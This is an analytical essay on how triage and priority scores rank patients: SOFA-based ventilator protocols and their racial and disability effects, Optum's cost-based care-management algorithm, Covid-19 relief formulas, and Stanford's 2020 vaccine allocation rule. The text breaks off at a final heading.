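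The calculation began with the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. Doctors rate the lungs, circulation, liver, kidneys, blood clotting and brain from 0 (normal) to 4 (failing), for a total of up to 24. The policy converted that total into one to four points. The death rates below are for Black and white patients combined and come from *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021), which used American intensive care records from 2014 and 2015.

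| SOFA score | Points | Died in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1 | 3.6% |
| 6 to 8 | 2 | 12.2% |
| 9 to 11 | 3 | 24.2% |
| 12 or more | 4 | 49.7% |

The goal is for as many patients as possible to survive to hospital discharge. This reverses the order based on need, because the patients closest to death go last. Strictly speaking, the rule ranks patients by utility rather than benefit, because it doesn't subtract their chance of surviving without a ventilator. For a patient who cannot breathe alone, that chance is close to zero, so utility and benefit are nearly the same. However, the points are a crude measure of risk. The risk of death is about 9 percentage points higher for a patient with two points than for a patient with one, but about 25 percentage points higher for a patient with four points than for a patient with three.

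Next, doctors estimated how long the patient would live after recovering. An expectation of less than five years added two points, and less than one year added four. White's policy called this saving "life-years" and rejected the number of survivors as inadequate on its own as a goal. Under this system, a patient with mild organ failure who will probably die of cancer within a year scores 5, and a patient with severe organ failure but no other serious illness scores 4, so the cancer patient has lower priority. Judging by the table, the cancer patient has roughly a 96 percent chance of leaving hospital and the other patient about 50 percent. A reasonable person could prefer an even chance of a long life to near-certain survival for a few months, but mortality records cannot determine how much weight that preference should have.

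Hospitals could use the raw scores or sort patients into three colour groups: red for scores of 1 to 3, orange for 4 and 5, and yellow for 6 to 8. White's policy stated that any cut-off would be arbitrary, but it included the groups because small differences on a little-tested scale might otherwise decide who lived.

When there were too few ventilators for everyone in a colour band, younger patients went first, in age groups of 12 to 40, 41 to 60, 61 to 75, and over 75. The stated reason was that everybody should have an equal opportunity to live through the stages of life. The policy also recommended prioritising people vital to the emergency response, including cleaners who disinfect hospital rooms. This is a judgment of social usefulness, though a much narrower one than the Seattle committee made. Raw scores broke any remaining ties, and a lottery decided between patients with the same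 score.

The term "tiebreaker" understates the role of age. Everyone in the red band counted as tied, so a 40-year-old with a score of 3 would go ahead of a 41-year-old with a score of 1. If both scores came from SOFA alone, the hospital would choose a patient with about a 24 percent risk of death over one with about a 4 percent risk.

White's policy stated these goals openly, and anyone could download it. But the goals alone do not show how the points would combine. Families also could not contest the goals, because the policy allowed appeals against a first decision only on the grounds that the triage team had miscalculated the score or misapplied a tiebreaker.

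### The patient on dialysis

Suppose two 55-year-olds arrive with Covid-19 pneumonia, and each has a SOFA score of 8 before the kidneys are counted. One has healthy kidneys. The other has been on dialysis for years and was otherwise well last week, but her blood tests add the maximum four points for kidneys.

| | Other organs | Kidneys | SOFA score | Priority score | Band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
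| Healthy kidneys | 8 | 0 | 8 | 2 | Red |
| Long-term dialysis | 8 | 4 | 12 | 4 | Orange |

She drops one priority band even though the virus has done the same damage to both patients. Her kidney disease may reduce her chances somewhat, but the score counts a stable condition, already managed by dialysis, as if it were a new organ failure. If her doctors also expected the kidney disease to kill her within five years, she would get two more points and fall into the yellow band.

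If a patient has no points for life expectancy, the four kidney points change the colour only when the other organs score a total of between 8 and 11. In a hospital that used the 1 to 8 scale directly, they would worsen the priority of anyone whose other organs scored a total of between 2 and 11.

Pittsburgh gave no list of life-shortening diseases because its advisers on disability feared that doctors would apply one as a blanket judgment. The University of California did list conditions, and its rule added two points for dialysis, according to *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Under that rule's slightly different SOFA ranges, the woman on dialysis would score 3 for organ failure, which alone would place her in the top group, but the extra two points would move her to the second. *Scarce Resource Allocation for Critically ill Patients During the COVID-19 Pandemic*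 (Lin, Franco and colleagues) describes a São Paulo scheme that also counted end-stage kidney disease twice, once as a listed condition and once in SOFA.

There is no sign that anyone set out to penalise dialysis patients through SOFA. The protocols borrowed a score that European specialists had developed in 1994 for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its developers wrote that they had designed it "not to predict outcome but to describe a sequence of complications".

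### Did SOFA overestimate deaths among Black patients?

SOFA scores kidney function by creatinine level, and Miller and colleagues note that Black patients have higher average levels than white patients whose kidneys work equally well. Kidney allocation used a race adjustment that made Black patients look healthier. SOFA has no such adjustment, so it may make them look sicker, and a ventilator protocol gives sicker patients lower priority.

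Miller and colleagues examined 111,885 intensive care stays, 16,688 of them by Black patients, among 95,549 adults at 118 hospitals. The researchers calculated each patient's SOFA score around the time of admission, grouped patients according to three published protocols, and compared how many in each group died. The median score was 4 for both Black and white patients. But in the group with the best SOFA scores under the Pittsburgh protocol, 2.7 percent of Black patients died, compared with 3.8 percent of white patients. After the researchers adjusted for differences between hospitals, the odds of death in that group were 35 percent lower for Black patients.

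They then asked how many Black patients the protocols would wrongly push down. They raised the SOFA cut-off for Black patients until the two races had equal death rates among those eligible for a ventilator, which took about two points. The patients who became eligible were the ones they counted as wrongly excluded:

| Protocol | SOFA scores in the top group | Black patients wrongly excluded, severe shortage | Intermediate shortage |
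|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 0 to 5 | 15.6% | 6.5% |
| New York | 0 to 7 | 9.0% | 2.3% |
| Maryland | 0 to 8 | 6.5% | 2.3% |

In a mild shortage, Pittsburgh's rule would wrongly exclude only 2.3 percent of Black patients, but those 379 cases were more than half of the 669 in which it would exclude a Black patient.

The 15.6 percent figure is probably too high. Equal average death rates do not show that each reclassified patient was as likely to survive as the white patients who just made the cut-off. In the simplest comparison of patients with identical scores, Black patients did significantly better only at scores of 0 to 3 and 5, and patients with those scores were already in Pittsburgh's top group.

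*Equitably Allocating Resources during Crises* (Ashana, Anesi and colleagues, 2021), a separate study of 113,158 patients with sepsis or respiratory failure at 27 hospitals, supports the same conclusion. About a quarter of the patients were Black. SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. In a simulation, 9.4 percent of all Black patients were wrongly placed below the top priority group. Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores*, a post by one of the researchers, indicates that they made up about four-fifths of the Black patients in the lower groups. Leaving creatinine out of SOFA reduced the racial error, which supports the suspicion about the kidney points.

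Age explains part of the gap. SOFA does not include age, and the Black patients in Miller's records were nearly eight years younger on average. In the main sample of *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care*, 20.5 percent of Black patients died, while SOFA predicted 23.6 percent. Adding age to the score lowered the prediction to 22.7 percent, so most of the error remained.

It is less clear that SOFA had the same flaw when used for Covid-19 patients. *SOFA score performs worse than age for predicting mortality* (Sherak, Sajjadi and colleagues, 2024) examined 2,648 Covid-19 patients in a Connecticut hospital system, including 673 Black patients. Among those with scores of at least 3, death rates did not differ significantly by race. But *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19*, which covered the same hospitals, found that Black patients were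 more likely than white patients to score 6 or above.

If both findings hold, the score predicted deaths fairly and would still have given more Black patients low priority. In *Assessment of a Crisis Standards of Care Scoring System for Resource Prioritization*, staff scored 498 intensive care patients in advance during a Covid-19 surge, and the proportion in the lowest priority group was nearly twice as high for Black patients as for everyone else. A better-calibrated score would correct mistaken predictions, but it would not help people who really are sicker because they have had worse housing, jobs or medical care. Whether a hospital should make up for those disadvantages is a question about what its goal should be.

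Unlike some other studies, *Assessment of Disparities Associated With a Crisis Standards of Care Resource Allocation* found no racial disparity at the two Florida hospitals it examined. Miller and colleagues cite it but object that it compared how many people of each race fell into each group without checking who survived.

### Predicting death from Covid-19

Sherak and colleagues also tested how often SOFA correctly identified which of two patients would die, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

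| Patients | SOFA | Age alone |
|---|---|---|
| All Covid-19 patients | 68% | 80% |
| Covid-19 patients in intensive care | 56% | 70% |
| Intensive care patients before the pandemic | 74% | 63% |

The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) score was the better predictor of death before the pandemic but not during it. Many guidelines treated a score of 6 or more as a sign that a patient was unlikely to survive, but only a third of Covid-19 patients with such scores died.

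ContagionLive's *SOFA Score Insufficient for Predicting COVID-19 Mortality Before Intubation* summarises earlier research on 675 ventilated patients in the American Southwest, which also found that age predicted death better than SOFA scores did. Those researchers suggested that Covid-19 mainly attacks the lungs, so the scores for other organs vary little. Sherak and colleagues doubted this explanation because their Covid-19 patients' scores varied as much as those of other patients.

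One paper, *Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score and Mortality Prediction*, reports a strikingly different result. The score ranked pairs correctly 88 percent of the time among 320 patients with severe breathing trouble at a single hospital. Only 111 of them went on a ventilator, so the sample is small and less relevant to a choice among people who all need one.

*Modeling Outcomes Using Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)* applied rules adapted from New York's guidelines to 205 patients who had received ventilators in the spring of 2020. Under those rules, 117 of them would have been refused a ventilator or taken off one, and 28 of those 117 survived. This suggests that a plausible protocol might turn away patients who would survive with a ventilator, but it does not prove that the rules would have increased deaths overall, since other people could have used the freed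 ventilators.

Giving age a large role would have improved the predictions, but it would also have given older people lower priority more often. A hospital that leaves age out accepts a less accurate score in order to treat old and young alike. That may well be the right decision, but it is a moral one, and someone who reads only a list of six organs would not know that anyone had made it.

### The disability complaints

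Some protocols explicitly listed groups of patients who could be excluded. A 2010 Alabama document allowed hospitals to refuse ventilators to people with "profound mental retardation" or "moderate to severe dementia", and appeared to treat age as a possible ground for exclusion. Two advocacy groups, the Alabama Disabilities Advocacy Program and The Arc, complained to the civil rights office of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS).

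On April 8, 2020, HHS announced a settlement with the state in *OCR Reaches Early Case Resolution With Alabama* (2020). Alabama had issued new guidelines in February, but the old criteria remained on state websites and it was unclear whether they still applied. The state agreed to remove them, to say publicly that they were not in effect, and not to single out disabilities or use fixed age limits in future. OCR closed the case without finding Alabama liable.

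Tennessee also changed its plan in June to prevent discrimination based on disability or age, according to HHS's *OCR Resolves Complaint with Tennessee After it Revises its Triage Plans* (2020). JD Supra, a legal news site, reports a settlement with Utah that August. Walsh and colleagues report that several more states revised their protocols after OCR issued further guidance in 2022.

These settlements did not forbid all use of age. The Network for Public Health Law's *Legal Issues Underlying Key Decisions Regarding Scarce Resources* (2021) explains that the federal guidance let doctors consider age as one clinical factor in an individual assessment. The rule in the Canadian province of Saskatchewan, as Walsh and colleagues simulated it, went further by putting people aged 80 or over in the last group if they scored 5 or more on a frailty scale, which rates how much help a person needs in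 daily life.

Alabama's exclusions were easy to challenge because a layperson could read them and see who would be refused. SOFA is harder to challenge because someone has to work through the points to see whom it disadvantages. JD Supra reports that advocates also objected to SOFA, arguing that it could misjudge disabled people who were otherwise healthy and likely to survive their acute illness. The woman on dialysis is one such patient.

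### Pittsburgh's revised policy

White's team rewrote its policy about a year later. The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021) dropped SOFA as the preferred measure and suggested LAPS2, a score based on laboratory tests. In the study by Ashana and colleagues, LAPS2 ranked pairs of patients correctly 76 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for SOFA. It still overestimated deaths among Black patients, but by less than SOFA did.

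The new policy also removed the penalty for people expected to live less than five years, keeping only the penalty for those likely to die within a year. As a result, someone expected to live three years would rank equally with someone expected to live thirty. Britain's liver score also ignored later years, but officials there cited the available data and did not tell young patients how the limit would disadvantage them. White's team stated the consequence and gave a moral reason for it: to avoid penalising people whose disabilities or poverty had shortened their life expectancy.

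The policy introduced two new deductions from the triage score, each of which raised a patient's priority. Essential workers in risky jobs, such as bus drivers and grocery clerks, had a point deducted in return for the danger they had accepted. Residents of the most deprived neighbourhoods also had a point deducted, because triage based on even an accurate forecast would turn away more poor people and more people of colour. A triage officer could look up the neighbourhood from a home address in under a minute. Neighbourhood is a rough proxy for disadvantage, since the deduction also helps prosperous people in deprived areas and misses poor people who live elsewhere. According to the policy, using race directly would face major legal and political barriers.

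Protocols differed widely in how much weight they gave considerations such as critical-worker status. California's rule, in the version Walsh and colleagues simulated, exempted critical workers from triage for three days and then subtracted four points from their scores, while Pittsburgh's subtracted one.

The new policy still said that lower scores indicate "higher predicted benefit from critical care", as they had in 2020. This description no longer fitted the score, because a bus driver's deduction is given in return for taking a risk and does not predict recovery. The sentence is probably a leftover, since the policy openly defends the deductions elsewhere, but a triage officer who repeated it to a family would be presenting credit given for moral reasons as a medical forecast.

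### Who may write the rules in Germany

In December 2021, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that lawmakers had a duty to protect disabled people from discrimination in triage. The federal parliament responded with section 5c of the law on infectious diseases. According to Deutscher Behindertenrat, a council of disability organisations, 14 doctors then challenged the section as an intolerable limit on their professional freedom, with backing from the doctors' union Marburger Bund.

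The court ruled in their favour and struck down section 5c in a decision it published on November 4, 2025, which the Library of Congress summarises in *Germany* (2025). It found that the section infringed the constitutional freedom of occupation and that the federal parliament had no power to enact it. The court reasoned that a triage rule deals with the consequences of a pandemic and does not help to fight one, so making such rules falls to the *Länder*, Germany's states.

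In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), the federal and state commissioners for disabled people pointed out that the court had not considered whether the rule itself was fair. They urged the states to agree quickly on a common rule. After the court's 2021 ruling, however, the Senat von Berlin, the city-state's government, had told a legislator that only the federal government could propose such a law.

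Many doctors welcomed the decision. *Besser spät als nie* (2025), an editorial in the Hesse medical association's journal, *Hessisches Ärzteblatt*, declared that no law could ever regulate triage because each case needs a medical judgment guided by ethics, humanity and responsibility. The choice still depends on values when it is left to doctors, but those values may differ from one doctor to the next, and patients have no text that sets them out.

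### A written score or a doctor's judgment

White's policy, by contrast, never let a patient's own doctor decide. The rationale was that a separate triage team would be more objective, would not be torn between its own patient and a stranger, and would spare the treating doctors some distress. The policy limited shifts to 13 hours, required daily records, and barred triage officers from applying any principle not in the document. An exhausted doctor at the bedside has none of these restraints, which risks the unequal results of Bobbitt's "Hippocratic Paradox".

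A written score can also be tested on past cases, which is impossible with reasons that doctors never recorded. Researchers applied SOFA to more than 100,000 old records and found which patients it would have misjudged. But none of these studies compared the protocols with the choices doctors would have made, so the claim that a score is fairer than a tired doctor has not been tested directly.

The case of the woman on dialysis supports letting a doctor decide, because a doctor would know that her kidney results were normal for her and could disregard them. A triage officer bound by the table would have to count them, and the woman's appeal would fail because her score had been calculated correctly. Hospitals could keep the benefits of a written rule by adding an exception, such as ignoring kidney points for anyone already on long-term dialysis.

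A written rule does not guarantee that patients in different hospitals get the same treatment. *Comparison of 2 Triage Scoring Guidelines for Allocation of Mechanical Ventilators* applied two guidelines to the same intensive care patients. One put 4.3 percent of them in the lowest-priority group and the other put 8.9 percent, and the two groups had substantially different members.

### Protocols that stayed on paper

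In the spring of 2021, the Penn LDI post stated that many hospitals had been on the brink of scarcity but none had yet needed to use their triage protocols. This statement covers only the first year of the pandemic. Miller and colleagues write that Los Angeles County came close to activating its crisis standards, and they doubt that hospitals there would have shared their resources freely.

Walsh and colleagues studied one large hospital system in New York City, the centre of the first American surge, and describe its care as "almost but not formally rationed". The system owned 263 ventilators before the pandemic, not counting anaesthesia machines. The researchers assumed that rationing would begin when 250 were in use. That was 72 percent of the number in use at the peak, when about 350 patients were on ventilators. By then the hospitals had found more than 80 extra machines, and all 2,365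 patients in the study received a ventilator.

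## Past spending used as a measure of need

The ventilator protocols were mostly never used, but American hospitals were already ranking millions of patients with another kind of score, which helped decide who received extra care. This "risk score", calculated by software, forecast how much each patient's treatment would cost in the coming year.

The extra care comes from "high-risk care management" programmes, which offer people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses, additional appointments and help co-ordinating their treatment. Going without a place is less immediately dangerous than going without a ventilator, but uncontrolled diabetes or high blood pressure can still kill. Places are few because the staff are expensive. Ideally a hospital would choose the patients the programme would help most, but that is hard to predict, so hospitals assume that the people in greatest need will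 benefit most. Much of the industry then uses health-care costs to measure need.

### What the 2019 study found

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, had a commercial algorithm's inputs, scores and target, along with records of what later happened to the patients. Outsiders rarely get all of this. They studied insured primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The article did not name the product, but *Population health tools may exacerbate health disparities* (2019) identified it as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group.

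The algorithm scored patients using the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, prescriptions and costs, but did not use race. The hospital automatically put forward for the programme anyone who scored above the 97th percentile. It asked doctors to consider enrolling their patients who scored above the 55th percentile.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

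To estimate the effect on enrolment, Obermeyer and colleagues simulated replacing a white patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it whenever the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically put forward rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. A hospital that adopted new software would probably see a smaller increase, because the simulation used the conditions patients actually had, which a working model would have to predict.

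### How an accurate forecast misjudged need

The algorithm predicted costs well, as it was designed to do. Among patients with the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. An auditor who checked only the cost forecasts would have found little difference between the races.

Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. In a simplified case where each chronic condition adds $1,800 to a patient's annual bill, a Black patient would need about one more condition than a white patient to get the same cost-based score. A more accurate forecast of costs would not remove this disparity.

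The spending gap has several likely causes. Insured patients may still lack transport, time off work or child care. Obermeyer and colleagues also point to discrimination and mistrust, and cite an experiment in which Black patients accepted more preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor. The types of spending also differed. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist visits but more emergency care and dialysis.

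### Changing the target

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models, changing only the target each one predicted. None used race as an input. One target, "avoidable costs", was spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. The table shows what each model's top 3 percent of patients accounted for.

| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
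|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the measure of need from total costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black. It also lowered the selected patients' share of the hospital's spending by 4.4 percentage points and raised their share of its chronic illness by 4.3 points. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on what the programme is for.

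Doctors' decisions corrected little, although Optum's main defence was that its score was only one input and that doctors knew their patients' needs. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, compared with 18.3 percent in a simulation that filled the same places at random from patients with similar scores. Chance could easily explain that difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health from among those with similar scores would have raised the share to 26.9 percent.

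### What developers, hospitals and regulators did

After finishing their analysis, the researchers contacted the developer, which repeated it on almost 3.7 million commercially insured patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the developer then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. They agreed to keep working together without payment, hoping to include the improvement in a later version. According to *Population health tools may exacerbate health disparities*, Optum had not said as of November 2019 whether it would adopt the researchers' changes.

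The company was more defensive in public. It thanked the researchers for confirming that the model predicted cost well, but called their conclusions and the hospital's use of the model "misleading" in a statement quoted in Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm*.

Partners HealthCare, a Boston hospital system, had noticed a problem earlier, when its staff mapped the patients with high scores and found many of them in wealthy neighbourhoods. Partners added clinical information, such as missed appointments and multiple chronic conditions, and left the final choice to primary care doctors. In 2019 it replaced Optum's algorithm with a tool that used only chronic conditions. By then Partners was identifying only about 15 percent of its candidates by score alone, which shows that a hospital could limit the damage without changing the software.

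Another developer, Milliman, reported that its cost-predicting models passed a similar test. Rode and Leida (2020), in *Testing Milliman Advanced Risk Adjuster models for racial bias*, compared equal numbers of Black and white Medicare patients of similar ages. In the top 3 percent of scores from one model, white patients had an average of 21.7 chronic conditions and Black patients 21.5. Rode and Leida attribute this similarity partly to leaving past costs out of the inputs.

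Their design may help, but the test population may also explain the result. In the age-matched sample, Black patients had almost the same number of chronic conditions as white patients and cost about 7 percent more, so these averages did not show the spending gap behind the Optum result. The test also could not count illnesses that no doctor had diagnosed. It shows that a cost target doesn't produce the same racial gap everywhere, but it gives little assurance about a hospital where equally sick Black patients receive less treatment.

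On October 25, 2019, New York's financial services and health departments told UnitedHealth to stop using the algorithm or show that it did not discriminate. Their letter called the results unlawful "whether intentional or not", according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. That December, Senators Cory Booker and Ron Wyden asked two federal agencies and five large insurers what they were doing about such bias (Park, 2019, *Booker calls on CMS, UnitedHealth, BCBS & more to address bias*).

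In July 2024, New York's financial services department told insurers to test outside data and AI systems for unfair discrimination, according to Newsday's *Insurers must test AI for bias, New York State says*. The rule covers who can buy insurance and at what price, so it would not require a hospital to check what a score used to assign extra care is designed to predict.

Several researchers set up an initiative at the University of Chicago in November 2019 to help health organisations review their algorithms, and published the method in Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues' *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021). An organisation using the method writes down what an algorithm should predict and what it actually predicts, then compares the two for different groups of patients. The researchers found similar mismatches elsewhere. For example, a common emergency-room triage score partly reflects how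 many hospital resources a patient is likely to use, which varies with race and insurance as well as with how urgent the illness is.

### Hospital relief money in 2020

The same proxy can cause problems in a formula that uses no machine learning. In March and April 2020, Congress passed two laws that set aside a total of $175 billion for hospitals and other providers, to cover the cost of Covid-19 and replace income from postponed treatments. HHS, the federal health department, distributed much of the money according to past revenue.

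Suppose the relief equals 2 percent of revenue, and two hospitals treat the same number of equally sick patients. The one with well-insured patients earns $200 million a year and receives $4 million, while the one with many uninsured patients earns $150 million and receives $3 million. This gap has a racial pattern because, as Himmelstein, Ceasar and Himmelstein (2022) found in *Hospitals That Serve Many Black Patients Have Lower Revenues and Profits*, hospitals with the largest shares of Black patients earn less from patient care.

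Pragya Kakani, Amitabh Chandra, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ziad Obermeyer, the last two from the Optum study, estimated the effect in 3,124 counties. Relief averaged $411 per resident. SouthGATV's *Covid-19 relief fund allocation may shortchange Black communities, new research suggests* reports that counties with disproportionately large Black populations received $126 more per resident than others. But they had more Covid-19 than other counties with equal funding, so the extra money did not match their greater need. The researchers mostly estimated payments from the formula rather than using payment records.

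Other studies are less clear-cut, partly because HHS also sent money directly to hard-hit and rural hospitals. *Equity and the uneven distribution of federal COVID-19 relief funds* (2021) examined 2,709 hospitals and found that those serving communities with a very high share of Black residents tended to receive more funding. That does not contradict the county study, which examined whether the extra money was enough. However, the HHS inspector general's report *Targeted Provider Relief Funds Allocated to Hospitals Had Some Differences* found that communities with larger shares of Black or Hispanic residents received less per person from the $9.7 billion set aside for rural hospitals.

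When reporters asked about its choice, HHS said it had considered other measures, but they "would have taken much longer to implement". It distributed $62 billion in 40 days. Officials had therefore knowingly chosen speed over a closer measure of need. They also had a reason to look at revenue, since the money was partly meant to replace lost income, and a hospital that normally earns more can lose more. The formula was better suited to that purpose than to helping the hospitals with the most Covid-19 patients.

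### Mistake or undeclared aim?

The researchers mostly explain the Optum algorithm as a mistake. Hospitals wanted to find sick people, cost was easy to measure and closely related to illness, and few people checked where the two diverged. The developer's willingness to repeat the analysis and test a new target supports this account. So does industry practice, since a Society of Actuaries review had judged ten widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost.

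But Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the programme also existed at least partly to reduce costs. The patients they studied were in "risk-based contracts", under which a health system can lose money if treatment costs more than expected. A finance department can use "risk" to mean that loss, while a doctor or patient would naturally take it to mean danger to health. Optum told reporters that the model "was designed to" predict cost, yet it marketed Impact Pro as a way to find the people who would benefit most from care programmes. *Introducing the Team Card*, a paper on governing medical AI, treats the case as a choice between cutting costs and widening access to care. On that view, a better target corrects the score only if the hospital first decides that health matters more than savings. Even the developer's improved target included cost, so somebody still had to decide how much weight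 to give it.

Saving money may not fully explain why total cost was chosen as the target. Care programmes save money mainly by preventing emergencies, and they increase some other spending, such as primary care. A hospital that cared only about money should therefore have preferred to predict avoidable costs. In the experiment with different targets, the model built to predict avoidable costs captured more of them than the total-cost model did, and also selected more Black patients. Total cost was thus a poor target even for saving money, which suggests that convention and convenience influenced the choice.

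Design records and sales contracts from before 2019 would help to distinguish the two explanations. If customers asked to identify the sickest patients and nobody compared cost with illness, the target was a mistake. If customers asked to identify the most expensive patients but told doctors that the score measured health needs, they were concealing their aim. It would also help to know how managers judged the programmes. If a hospital closed a programme that improved health because it did not save money, then saving money came first.

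The available evidence suggests that the racial gap was unintended, but the model's developers knew that it predicted cost. That fact was probably obscured as the score passed from them to its users. In the playbook's hypothetical example, a manager calls such a model a "risk engine" but cannot say what it predicts until a colleague finds the answer in the developer's promotional material. Nobody in the example lies, but a doctor relying on the manager's description would not know that the score favours patients who already receive more care.

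After learning of the problem, Partners replaced its cost-based score with one based on illness, which suggests that it had wanted to find sick patients from the start. A hospital that read the study and kept ranking patients by total cost could no longer call the choice an oversight. Eight large insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined to comment on the results when Scientific American asked about them for *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*.

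## Stanford's vaccine queue, and who gets blamed when an algorithm decides

Hospitals bought the Optum software they used to rank patients, so a manager might not have known what it predicted. Stanford's hospital in California didn't have that excuse in December 2020, when it used its own scoring rule to rank staff for the first Covid-19 vaccines. The rule passed over nearly all the junior doctors treating Covid-19 patients, and a manager told them the algorithm hadn't worked.

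### Seven of the first 5,000 doses

Stanford had about 1,300 residents and fellows, who are doctors still training in a specialty. Only seven of them made the list for the first 5,000 doses, according to ProPublica's *Only Seven of Stanford’s First 5,000 Vaccines Were Designated for Medical Residents* (2020). That same week, the hospital was asking residents to volunteer for intensive care. Residents complained that the list included senior doctors who had been working from home and seeing patients by video.

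On Friday, December 18, the hospital invited journalists to watch the first injections, and residents and fellows protested outside the door. Estimates of the crowd range from a few dozen to more than 200. The Los Angeles Times' *Stanford ‘neglecting its front-line workers’ in COVID-19 vaccine rollout, doctors say* (2020) quoted the sign of one protester who had seen 16 Covid patients in the previous 24 hours, more than double the number of residents due to get the vaccine.

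This shortage was much briefer than the one in Seattle. Stanford expected nearly 25,000 doses by the end of the year, so a low rank meant a few more weeks of risk rather than no treatment. But infections were surging, and one resident told the Los Angeles Times that colleagues had been catching the disease and some lived with parents at higher risk.

### How the score worked

Each employee received a score between 0 and 3.48, and people with higher scores went first. These details come from a slide that the hospital confirmed to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Medicine tosses original algorithm, allocates more vaccines to front-line residents* (2020). The AI Incident Database, a public record of failures involving AI, lists three sources of points:

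- the employee's age, with priority for people of about 65 and over or 25 and under
- the employee's job, including how common Covid-19 was in that role and department
- guidelines from the California Department of Public Health

Stanford's algorithm used three job measures, and BigDATAwire's *Algorithm Gets the Blame for COVID-19 Vaccine Snafu* (2020) pointed out that two of them looked oddly similar: the prevalence of Covid-19 and the percentage positive, both by role and department. The third was the role's share of all the Covid tests the hospital had collected, which may be a poor measure of how often someone meets infected patients.

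One hypothetical doctor is 68 and normally works on a ward, but now sees patients by video from home. Another is a 29-year-old resident who moves between the emergency department and intensive care. The point values below are invented, and each source can add at most one point.

| | Age | Exposure at work | State guidelines | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior doctor, as recorded | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | 2.6 |
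| Resident, as recorded | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Senior doctor, where he really works | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Resident, where she really works | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |

The hospital's records list the senior doctor on his old ward, so he gets points for infections there. The resident has no fixed unit, so she gets none. Giving exposure more weight would not help her unless the records changed. Doubling its weight would raise his score to 3.2 but leave hers at 1, because she has no exposure points to double.

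With accurate records, the resident and the senior doctor tie at 2, so their order depends entirely on a value judgment about whether exposure or age should count for more. If exposure counts for even slightly more, the resident goes first.

Both kinds of fault seem to have affected the real list. Residents said they got zero points because they had no assigned location and fewer points because they were young, according to Palo Alto Online's *Stanford's resident doctors largely cut out of first COVID-19 vaccinations* (2020). Mary Leonard, who chaired the pediatrics department, blamed age. She wrote that the rule would have reached most residents and fellows within the first 10,000 doses, but that leaders "did not recognize" that almost none would be in the first wave. Only 5,000 doses had arrived, and that number set the cutoff, so someone who checked the ranking against 10,000 doses could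 have thought it treated residents well.

### Preventing deaths or preventing infections

A vaccine rule can aim to minimize either deaths among staff or infections. Ross and Brodwin (2020), in *3 lessons learned from issues with Stanford's vaccine distribution algorithm*, concluded that Stanford's score seemed to aim at preventing deaths, which is why age mattered so much. Ziad Obermeyer, who led the Optum study, thought the score gave too much weight to the risk of serious illness and too little to the risk of infection.

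Adding points is a poor way to pursue the respectable goal of preventing deaths. A person's chance of dying of Covid-19 is the chance of catching it multiplied by the chance of dying once infected. For a senior doctor who never meets anyone, that product is close to zero, but a sum still gives him the full point for age.

But multiplying would not necessarily put the resident first. Suppose she has a 5 percent chance of infection over the next few weeks and a 1 in 5,000 chance of dying if infected, while he has a 0.5 percent chance of infection and a 1 in 50 chance of dying if infected. Her risk of death is then 1 in 100,000 and his is 1 in 10,000. On these made-up figures, a hospital that cared only about deaths among its own staff should vaccinate him first.

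The stronger argument for the residents is that front-line workers had to stay healthy to manage the pandemic, as Sharif Vakili, an internal medicine resident, told The Stanford Daily. He called vaccinating some senior faculty and administrators first "reckless from a societal standpoint". An infected resident can also pass the virus to patients. And the residents were being asked to take risks for everyone else, the reason Pittsburgh's revised ventilator policy later gave for favouring bus drivers.

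California's guidance, CDPH (2020), had already advised facilities to consider risk factors "in sequence", starting with exposure at work and then moving to age. In that order, age only separates people whose exposure is similar, so a 29-year-old working in intensive care comes before a 68-year-old working from home, however large the age gap. Stanford's slide listed the state guidelines as one of several sources of points, which isn't the same as following their order, because age can outweigh exposure when points are added together.

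Whitney Robinson, an epidemiologist at the University of North Carolina, made a similar criticism on Twitter. Health workers were early in the national queue because of their exposure, and she argued that ranking them by age gives "ludicrous results".

### Arithmetic that people wrote

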